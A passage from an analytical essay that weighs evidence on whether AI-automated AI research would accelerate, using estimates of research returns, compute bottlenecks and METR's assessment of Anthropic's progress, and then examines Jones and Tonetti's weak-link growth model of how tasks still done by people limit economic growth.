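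## Do returns to AI research diminish slowly enough, and is AI already speeding it up?

Competition affects how much research firms are willing to pay for, and r determines how much progress they get for it. If AI systems did all the research on AI software with a fixed number of chips, progress would speed up if r were above one and slow down if it were below. Published estimates of r range from about 0.8 to 3.5. AI companies already use their models to help with research, so we can also check directly whether their research is speeding up.

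### Estimating r from past research

When a technology improves at a steady rate, r is that rate divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) uses this method, measuring research effort as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year and research effort by about 7% a year, so r is about 5. For the American economy as a whole, the same method gives 0.32, which is the r of about a third mentioned earlier.

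Ideas got harder to find in both cases. The chip industry needed 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971 to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years. But chips improved by a factor of more than 100,000 over the same period, which is why r is so high.

Economists usually measure software progress by how much computing power a program needs to reach a fixed result. Halving that amount counts as doubling the software. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho applied this measure to chess engines in 2024 and estimated r at 0.83. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) lists several other estimates from Epoch AI, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* adds later ones by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

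| Technology | r | Range | Estimated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 0.32 | | Bloom and colleagues |
| Chess engines | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | | Epoch AI |
| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | | Epoch AI |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Problem solvers | 3.5 | | Epoch AI |
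| Chips | 5 | | Bloom and colleagues |

The estimate for language models is the most relevant, and its whole range is above one, but it is also one of the hardest to trust. Dividing the growth rate of progress by the growth rate of research effort gives the true r only once progress has caught up with effort, and OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022. The true r is higher than this ratio if some of the benefit of that hiring is still to come, and lower if AI tools have added research effort that isn't counted in the headcount.

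An r that credits all progress to researchers is probably too high, because some of the progress comes from gathering more data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models on every combination of the public training methods and public data collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient, so data account for about two thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Some of the data gain came from research, such as working out which web pages to discard, but some came from collecting more of the web or paying people to write things down, which AI researchers can't necessarily speed up.

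### Researchers or their computers?

A more serious problem is that AI researchers need computing power for experiments, and AI companies have added researchers and chips at the same time. If software improved mainly because the companies could run more experiments, adding many more AI researchers without adding chips would achieve much less than the estimates of r imply.

If software improves by 92% a year and the number of researchers grows by 86%, both continuously compounded, then r is 92/86, or 1.07. But if computing power for experiments also grows fourfold a year, and researchers and computing power each account for half of research effort with an elasticity of substitution of one, total effort grows by 112% a year and r falls to 0.82. If the number of chips is fixed from now on, only the researchers' half can keep growing, and the return to extra researchers alone is about 0.41, well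 below the threshold of one.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill make a similar correction for chips. If human thought makes up 60% of the inputs to chip research, the return to thought alone is about 3. They double this because a better chip lets a company train a more capable model as well as run more copies of it. They then reduce it to about 4, still well above one, because the easier discoveries have already been made.

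In a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that software doubles between one and four times each time research effort doubles. After allowing for limits on computing power, they consider 0.5 to 2 a reasonable range for r today. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance that fully automated research would accelerate by itself at roughly 50% for software, about 65% for chip design and about 80% for the building of chips by robots. All three figures leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

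The correction above assumed an elasticity (σ) of one between computing power and research labour. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how each company's computing power per researcher changed as computing got cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate of σ is 2.58 in their first specification and −0.10 in their second. The second estimate is effectively zero, since σ can't be negative in theory.

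For example, suppose the price of computing halves relative to wages, and a company responds by using six times as much computing power per researcher. Measured by computing power, σ is about 2.58, so the company seems very willing to replace researchers with computers. But suppose training its largest model also takes six times as much computing power as before. An experiment at that scale then costs three times as much relative to wages, and the company runs the same number of them per researcher as before, so σ measured in those experiments is zero.

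The two specifications therefore differ in what they assume researchers need computing power for. If small experiments show researchers most of what they need to know about large models, the first is closer to the truth, and AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips by thinking harder about small experiments. If only experiments near full scale are informative, the second is closer, and extra researchers would soon have to wait for the same machines. We can't tell which is right from four companies' spending over a decade, especially as the companies may have bought more chips for reasons unrelated to price, such as investors' enthusiasm.

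Even in the pessimistic case, better algorithms may offer a way round the limit. Eth and Davidson point out that past improvements have made experiments and training runs more efficient. If AI systems keep improving algorithms, the same chips could run more experiments each year or finish each one sooner. But companies may not use the savings this way, since they have generally used them to train larger models, which keeps experiments at the frontier compute-intensive.

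### Efficiency and capability

Most estimates of r treat cheaper AI researchers and more capable ones as interchangeable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026 by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, treats them separately. The usual assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than any particular leading researcher, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

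In the model, research consists of many tasks with σ between tasks below one, and AI can do a share f of them. The number of human researchers and the number of chips running AI researchers are both fixed. Progress keeps accelerating only if two returns are both above one:

efficiency return = growth of AI's work per chip / growth of research effort

capability return = rate at which 1 − f shrinks / [(1 − σ) × growth of research effort]

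If only the first is above one, AI becomes ever more efficient at its own tasks, but the tasks that need people slow everything else down. If only the second is above one, AI learns to do new tasks, but each task gets less AI labour because the total is fixed.

The efficiency return is r adapted to the cost of running models rather than training them. Tadepalli combines four estimates of how quickly AI has become more efficient and gets 92% a year. Staff at the leading companies grew by about 86% a year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a return of 1.07, just above the threshold. The estimate that most directly measures running costs, 117% a year, would by itself give a return of 1.36.

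Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do, so the capability return has to be estimated indirectly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to have a 50% chance of completing it. This *time horizon* has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software and the rest to computing power. The spread of task lengths in METR's tests implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. With σ between tasks at 0.61, the capability return is 3.45.

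Both returns are above one on the central figures, though the first only just. When Tadepalli varies the six inputs across the published ranges, both conditions hold in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. Learning how fast efficiency is improving would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, more than learning all the other inputs would. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

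As Tadepalli says, the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion. I expect the factors the model omits to lower that probability more than they raise it.

The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which Whitfill and Wu found irreplaceable in their second specification. It also assumes that the 96 tasks in METR's tests resemble AI research in general. METR needs tasks that it can time and grade, but researchers also do plenty of work that doesn't fit those requirements, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. Anthropic's ratings of how far AI has automated each of 378 categories of its own model research would be a better basis for the estimate, but Anthropic has published only the totals.

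### Do AI tools make developers faster?

People still direct AI research, so the most basic evidence on current systems is how much faster people work with them. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, though afterwards they believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

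METR repeated the trial with newer tools and published results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though neither result rules out zero effect. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because many programmers declined to take part or withheld some of their tasks rather than work without AI. The trial therefore missed some of the work in which AI helped most. This bias will become harder to avoid as programmers come to depend on the tools.

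Self-reported gains are much bigger. METR (2026) cites estimates of around two times from its own research and around four times from Anthropic's documentation for its Mythos Preview model, and notes that both sources urge caution. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The 2025 trial makes it hard to put much weight on such figures.

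Counting code avoids the problem of self-deception, but research output may grow much less than code output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and σ between coding and other work is one, eight times as much code would mean 2.8 times as much research. If coding and other work are instead needed in fixed proportions, even instant coding could at most double a researcher's output, because the other half of the work would take as long as before.

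In that case, useful code couldn't rise more than twofold either, a point raised in the discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher. An eightfold rise would have to include a lot of code that nobody would previously have thought worth writing. Similarly, one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code, and now try many more. Those extra experiments are presumably less promising on average than the ones people chose before, and they still have to wait for computing power. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a survey of people who use AI tools.

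### Improvements that AI has made to AI

AI has also improved training code and chips directly. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had sped up an important part of Gemini's training code by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. The agent also found a way to simplify an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips.

Because Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, these improvements are a case of AI helping to improve itself. But a gain of 1% is small. If efficiency improves by 92% a year, as in Tadepalli's central estimate, 1% is about four days' progress.

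A public contest called the nanoGPT speedrun offers a way to track such contributions over time. Entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. METR (2026) counts four recent contributions credited to AI agents as of April 2026. Advances from the contest can be useful outside it, since at least one earlier entry, a training method called Muon, was later used in large commercial models. But METR warns that the agents may have seen relevant ideas in their training data, in which case they would be applying other people's discoveries.

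### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

A company can adopt thousands of small improvements, so the best test is whether its models are getting better faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the team concluded they probably are. The team judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

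METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR didn't test the unreleased models itself.

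The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that public models alone could suggest a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, with progress at much the same pace before and after. Later internal models make a lasting speedup more plausible.

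METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It roughly guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so AI multiplies it by about 1.7. The guess is subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagree about how much AI contributed. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

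*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread of short posts begun in 2024, offers a different explanation, which is that AI companies started using reinforcement learning on a large scale to train models to reason step by step. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's progress showed no such change that year but doubled in speed in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. Epoch AI also finds that the best score from any company began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared.

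This explanation fits the public scores well. It also fits METR's finding that progress sped up by only 1.4 times when the analysis includes every developer's models, since a company that is catching up can accelerate without the frontier doing the same. METR also considers whether that gap arose because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The catch-up explanation fits less well with METR's judgement that AI's contribution had grown by October 2026. Outsiders can't check that judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

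How the speed-up is measured matters to Anthropic's own rules. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company's safety policy has a threshold for progress that is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, where AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of the report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

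### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI has published a different kind of measurement, its models' loss after pretraining, the stage before any reinforcement learning. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyse the figures with a METR colleague in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training.

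From 2022 to early 2026, the logarithm of perplexity, a standard way to express loss, fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%. The speedup is striking because loss normally gets harder to reduce as it falls.

Unlike the Anthropic study, this one uses public data, but the data don't identify a cause. A commenter in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, offers a fairly ordinary possible explanation. The commenter argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of human research and a backlog of computing power all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research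 coming to fruition together.

A delay could account for much of the sevenfold change, and perhaps all of it. By a rough calculation, the logarithm of perplexity fell by an average of about 0.06 a year over the nine months since February and the two years before them. That is still nearly three times the pace of those two years alone, but that pace is too low a baseline if OpenAI was stuck for half of that time.

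Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's, stresses that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

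Broad capability indices don't show the break that OpenAI's loss does. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use long outputs. A model that predicts each word better doesn't necessarily make better use of thousands of words of reasoning. Until somebody tests that idea, we shouldn't read a sevenfold change in loss as a sevenfold change in the pace of AI progress.

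### Faster once, or faster and faster?

Cotra notes that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The parameter r is meant to indicate whether it compounds, and a single doubling of speed is compatible with either outcome.

Suppose AI tools double research effort once and then stop improving, while staff numbers keep growing at 86% a year. With λ at 1, progress immediately doubles in speed, but after a year it is only 27% faster than it would have been, and after two years 10% faster. If crowding slows research more, with λ at 0.3, doubling the speed takes a bigger boost, but the gain lasts longer, and progress is still 63% faster after a year. METR's data, which cover only about a year since the change, count against a one-off boost that fades quickly but can't rule out one that fades slowly.

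Sustaining twice the old rate of software progress also requires research effort to grow much faster. With r at 1.07, effort had to grow about 2.4-fold a year to maintain the old rate, and would have to grow 5.6-fold a year to maintain double that rate. If companies keep hiring as before, AI has to multiply each researcher's output by a further 2.4 every year to stop progress from slowing down. If they stop hiring, AI has to supply the whole 5.6-fold increase.

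Software improving at the doubled rate would multiply the work AI does per chip by 6.3 a year, slightly more than the 5.6 required. So if AI did all the research and experiments weren't a constraint, the loop could just about sustain itself. But METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though staff described "signs of life". As long as those parts still need people, some of the 6.3-fold increase is wasted.

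Anthropic and OpenAI have also kept adding people and chips. METR ruled out *faster growth* in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but that doesn't show that progress would have continued without any growth. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A company could get much closer to an answer by holding one research team's staff and chips constant for a year and measuring whether its progress still sped up. None of the published figures comes from such a test.

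## How far would tasks that still need people hold growth back?

Even if AI research keeps speeding up, the whole economy can grow much faster only if AI also helps with the rest of the work. Economists call essential tasks that improve slowly *weak links*, because they limit output however much everything else improves. Kremer developed the idea in 1993, partly in response to the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger after cold weather made its rubber O-rings brittle.

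In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) applies the idea to computing. People now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they aren't 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, engines, computers and the internet arrived. Jones thinks AI could well raise that rate. But he also considers the gloomier possibility that those inventions only kept growth from slowing, and that AI will do the same.

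### A model with weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti build a growth model around weak links and fit it to American data. This account uses version 0.4, a preliminary draft dated 29 March.

Output in the model requires a fixed list of tasks, and either machines or people can do each one:

output of a task = a_i × K_i + b_i × L_i

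Here K_i and L_i are the machines and workers assigned to task i, and a_i and b_i are the amounts of the task that one machine and one worker each do in a year. Machines can replace people completely within a task, but one task can't fully replace another because σ is below one. For example, a farm with infinitely fast ploughs would still need someone or something to pick the fruit.

The tasks stay the same, but the ways of doing them change. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. Firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than people, which happens as machines improve and wages rise.

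Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Workers did the other 19% in 2023 but received 58% of the income. In this model, the tasks that machines do well become cheap, and most of the money goes to the tasks that are still scarce.

### What would infinitely good machines add?

Suppose machines became infinitely productive at some group of tasks that now accounts for a fraction v of all costs. The production function adds up one term for each group of tasks:

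Y^((σ−1)/σ) = sum of α_j × Y_j^((σ−1)/σ)

Here Y_j is the amount of work done in group j, and the constant α_j reflects the group's importance. In a competitive economy, each term's fraction of the sum equals the group's share of costs.

Since σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. As Y_j goes to infinity, its term therefore goes to zero, and the sum falls to 1 − v times its old value. Raising both sides to the power σ/(σ−1) gives

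new output / old output = (1 / (1 − v))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table shows how many times larger output would be.

| Share of costs (v) | σ between tasks = 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider all the cognitive work that a person could do remotely with a computer, which they put at about a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, doing all of it infinitely well would raise GDP by only about 19%. (They give 18%, which seems to be a slip.)

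The formula behind the 19% holds the output of every other task fixed, so it leaves the millions of accountants, programmers and others who used to do the cognitive work idle. If they all moved into the remaining human tasks, and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be about 48%, which is still a one-off increase rather than explosive growth. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, so the actual gain may be closer to 19% at first and to 48% later.

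The version of Jones's essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* has a similar calculation. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post by the journal's managing editor, replacing cognitive labour that makes up 50% of inputs raises GDP by 19%. This implies that σ between tasks is about 0.2, even lower than in the March draft.

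All these calculations assume that the set of tasks machines can do stays fixed. They are a good argument against expecting an economic explosion from better software alone, but they don't show what happens if machines keep taking over new tasks.

### Seventy years of automation

To find out how much that has mattered in the past, Jones and Tonetti split the growth of TFP into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead

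The baseline covers improvements unrelated to machines, such as people getting better at their tasks. The lead is how much faster machines improve than people do. Switching a task to machines adds nothing to growth at first, because firms switch when machines and people cost the same. It adds to growth afterwards, because the task then gets cheaper as fast as machines improve.

The baseline is the growth in labour's productivity that remains after subtracting automation's contribution. When machines take over a task, the same workers can concentrate on fewer tasks, which makes labour more productive. If machines take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, and σ is 0.3, this raises labour's productivity by 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4% a year. Labour's productivity, as the model defines it, grew by 2.3% a year in American private business from 1950 to 2023. Automation therefore accounts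 for all of that growth, and the baseline is about −0.1%. Because TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital received 35% of income on average, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. They find that 87% of the TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Machines would have done the old tasks so cheaply that firms spent almost nothing on them, and further improvements would hardly have mattered.

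The 1.7% comes from ChatGPT. Jones and Tonetti asked its Deep Research tool to list about 100 essential tasks in each sector and estimate what fraction of each was automated at ten-year intervals. They considered hiring research assistants instead, but this would have been a huge job. The published prompt for the car industry includes an instruction about "the fraction of farms" that have automated a task, presumably left over from the agriculture prompt. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results.

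If the true automation rate is half of ChatGPT's figure, automation explains only 1.2 points of the growth in labour's productivity, so the baseline rises to as much as 1.1% a year. The machines' lead could then be as small as 0.1 points instead of 3.6. The March draft doesn't give the lost growth for this case, but with a lead that small, the formula puts the minimum loss at no more than about 3%. These figures are bounds, so automation may still have mattered a great deal. But the 87% is no more reliable than ChatGPT's estimates of how people worked in 1950.

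The estimates also fit badly with some values of σ. If σ is 0.5, the baseline falls to −0.9% a year, which would mean people got steadily worse at their tasks for seventy years, or the economy became steadily less efficient in other ways. Either σ is below 0.5 or ChatGPT's automation rate is too high.

### Two simulations

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends a constant fraction of output on research, and the resulting ideas improve machines, which leads to more automation, more output and more research. They use λ = 1 and β = 3, so the return to research is a third, the same as the estimate for the whole American economy.

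We can't tell from the past how hard the last few tasks will be to automate, so the analysis covers three possibilities. Machines might eventually do everything, 3% of tasks might always need people, or the human share might keep shrinking without ever reaching zero.

In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern and machines improve 3.6 points a year faster than people. Growth rises from 2% a year to only about 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, income per person is 13% higher than it would have been with steady growth. The three possibilities look the same for the first 75 years and then separate. If machines can do everything, growth eventually explodes, though the wait is long. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts it at about two centuries. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to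 0.5% a year, the rate at which people themselves are assumed to improve. (Jones and Tonetti say they chose the 0.5% by introspection.)

In the third case, growth climbs very slowly towards 19% a year, because Jones and Tonetti calculate a loop gain of 0.95, just below the level that causes an explosion. This result is sensitive to the long-run capital share. They use 36%, but their own formula gives 41% with the parameters they list. That raises the loop gain to about 1.14, so growth would explode in this case too. The difference would hardly affect growth this century.

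The second simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth now starts at 4.2% a year in 2020, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

The loop gain here is about 2.06, so the exponent e in the hyperbolic equation is 1.06. With growth starting at 4.2%, the simple formula for the time to infinity gives about 22 years. The simulation takes nearly 40 because people are still doing some of the essential tasks for most of that time. In this case, the weak links delay the explosion by less than two decades. That is much less reassuring than the paper's subtitle, *How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*.

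The simulated economy was already growing about twice as fast as the real one in 2020, so its dates aren't forecasts. They have also changed between drafts. Jones's May 2026 slides show growth reaching 13% by 2040 in the computer case, and slightly faster growth in the historical case as well. In the January draft, income in 2060 in the historical case was 19% above the steady path rather than 13%.

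Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect something in between, so growth in 2040 could be anywhere from just over 2% to 10% or more. The result depends mostly on how quickly machines improve at the tasks that people now do, a rate the model bases on the past.

### How both elasticities can be right

In Nordhaus's model, growth accelerates only if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and labour is above one. Jones and Tonetti put σ between tasks at 0.3, yet their model can still produce explosive growth. Both results can hold because cheaper machines have two effects. Firms use more machines in tasks that are already automated, and they automate new tasks. Only the first effect depends on σ between tasks.

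Suppose a firm needs ten tasks in fixed proportions, so σ between them is zero. Machines do four and people do six, and each task costs $10. If machines become 10% cheaper and nothing else changes, spending on them falls from $40 to $36, and capital's share of costs falls too.

But suppose the price cut makes machines just cheap enough to take over a fifth task. The firm then spends about $46 on machines and $50 on people, and capital's share rises from 40% to 48%. An economist who saw only the totals would calculate that σ between capital and labour is about 4, even though the tasks can't replace one another at all.

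So σ between capital and labour isn't a fixed fact about technology. It depends on how many tasks are close to the point where machines become cheaper than people. The three possibilities in Jones and Tonetti's simulations correspond roughly to Nordhaus's three cases, even though σ between tasks is 0.3 in all of them:

| The last tasks | Capital's share of income | Nordhaus's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
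| Some always need people | Falls to zero | σ between capital and labour below one |
| The human share shrinks forever but never reaches zero | Stays roughly constant | σ of one |
| Machines eventually do them all | Rises to 100% | σ above one |

This partly fills the gap in Nordhaus's model, which has no equation for σ, and it explains why σ could fall once firms have automated the easy tasks.

*Data-Driven Automation* finds a similar effect in its model of the data loop. Capital's share of income rises even if σ between tasks is below one, because the spread of machines to new tasks more than offsets the falling cost of tasks already automated.

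The size of the economy could also matter. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a firm has to pay to train or adapt an AI system before using it for a task, which may be worthwhile if a thousand people do the task but not if only two do. The paper's model therefore calculates how easily AI replaces labour instead of assuming a fixed σ. As an economy grows, more tasks become big enough to be worth automating, which is another way for growth to lead to more growth.

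### How low is the elasticity between tasks?

No source here directly measures σ between tasks for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti infer it from estimates of σ between capital and labour, which should be higher than σ between tasks because firms can also automate new tasks. They cite a review of many published estimates that puts the average at 0.3, a study of manufacturing data that finds 0.5 to 0.7, and another recent study that finds 0.4 to 0.5. If these estimates are right, σ between tasks is probably well below one.

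Nordhaus's estimates for American business are all below one too, once he allows for technology that favours capital or labour. His long-period results for consumer spending also suggest that people don't easily replace one kind of output with another.

The result depends heavily on the exact value of σ, however. If σ is 0.6 instead of 0.3, infinitely good cognitive work raises output by 84% instead of 19%, even if the displaced workers stay idle. As with σ between capital and labour, an estimate based on small price changes may not hold once every input except human work is nearly free.

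Jones and Tonetti also report that the income American private businesses earned on computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% of value added during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. It has since fallen to 3.0%, even though the amount of computing has grown enormously. They describe this as exactly what to expect when σ is below one.

The fall is good evidence that more computing power doesn't automatically mean a bigger role for computers in the economy. It is weaker evidence about σ between tasks, because computers were taking over new work throughout the period. The share fell because prices dropped faster than businesses found new uses. With faster automation, it could have risen even with σ below one, as in the ten-task example. The figures also come from a 2024 release, so they miss most of the recent spending on AI data centres.

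### Would machines take over new tasks faster?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, finds the historical accounting reasonable but doubts that it can predict the effects of AI. He was responding to the January draft, but most of his objections also apply to the March one.

One objection is that the model has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines by the same percentage at every task, whereas companies would try hardest to automate whatever was holding them back, because that would be worth the most. This is a fair criticism of the equations, but the incentive isn't new. Hospitals and schools have spent a great deal on labour for decades, and anyone who could have automated nursing or teaching would have become very rich. The historical automation rate already reflects those efforts, so directed research will speed up automation only if AI makes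 the hard tasks easier to automate, not just more profitable.

Coey also notes that the model doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI can't improve itself any faster than the economy improves everything else. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues separate software and chips from general technology, but their explosion condition assumes that σ between tasks is one. It would be useful to fit a single model that makes this separation and also lets σ differ from one to the same data.

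He is probably right about tasks that people and machines do together. Jones and Tonetti assign each task entirely to one or the other, so in their model better computers never make people better at the tasks they still do. An electrician who uses AI to find a fault in half the time still does the rewiring, but does more of it each day. If AI helps with many such tasks, people could improve by more than 0.5% a year, and the weak links would hold growth back less even without further automation.

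Davidson and colleagues' extension with bottlenecks still allows an explosion if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, and we can use Jones and Tonetti's model to get a sense of what "fast enough" means. Suppose machines are already so good that only human work limits output. If the number of workers is constant, people are equally good at every task, and f is the fraction of tasks that machines do, then

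growth of output = rate at which 1 − f shrinks / (1 − σ) + growth of human productivity

With σ at 0.3, machines would have to take over about 14% of the remaining human tasks every year, halving the human share of tasks every five years, for automation to produce growth of 20% a year, Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity. That pace is about eight times the average since 1950 implied by ChatGPT's figures. If the pace stayed at 14%, growth would stay at 20%, so the pace would have to keep rising for growth to keep accelerating.

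*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models the same race within AI research, but holds the number of chips constant. The number of AI researchers must then grow through efficiency gains, which play the role of population growth in ordinary growth models.

Whether an eightfold increase in the pace of automation is plausible depends on how general AI systems are. Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading slowly more than twenty years after a famous 2005 race for them. He also notes that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that we should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists now, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

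Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, thinks this history is a poor guide because engineers built the earlier systems for one task at a time. Systems that can apply what they learn in one task to another should automate many tasks at about the same time, including those that looked hardest. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this. McCluskey expects robots that can do general work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

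By the formula above, 30% growth would require machines to take over about 21% of the remaining human tasks each year. Machines would easily reach that pace if McCluskey is right about robots, since people would soon have few essential tasks left. But his evidence is much stronger for cognitive work than for physical work. He relies partly on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, which come from tests of work on a computer. His claim that the trend extends to physical tasks rests mainly on progress in robot dexterity and on his view that the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering.

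Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and looking after a confused dementia patient at night. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever of these tasks the economy needs to grow. He adds that an economy could expand very quickly without automating some of them at all, whereas in the model every task is essential. If people still cared for dementia patients but robots built all the factories and power stations, GDP might grow explosively for a long time while the quality of care hardly changed. McCluskey still expects weak links to limit growth after 2030, but he thinks most of them will be things like energy supply.

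## Would investment costs, energy or land stop the loop?

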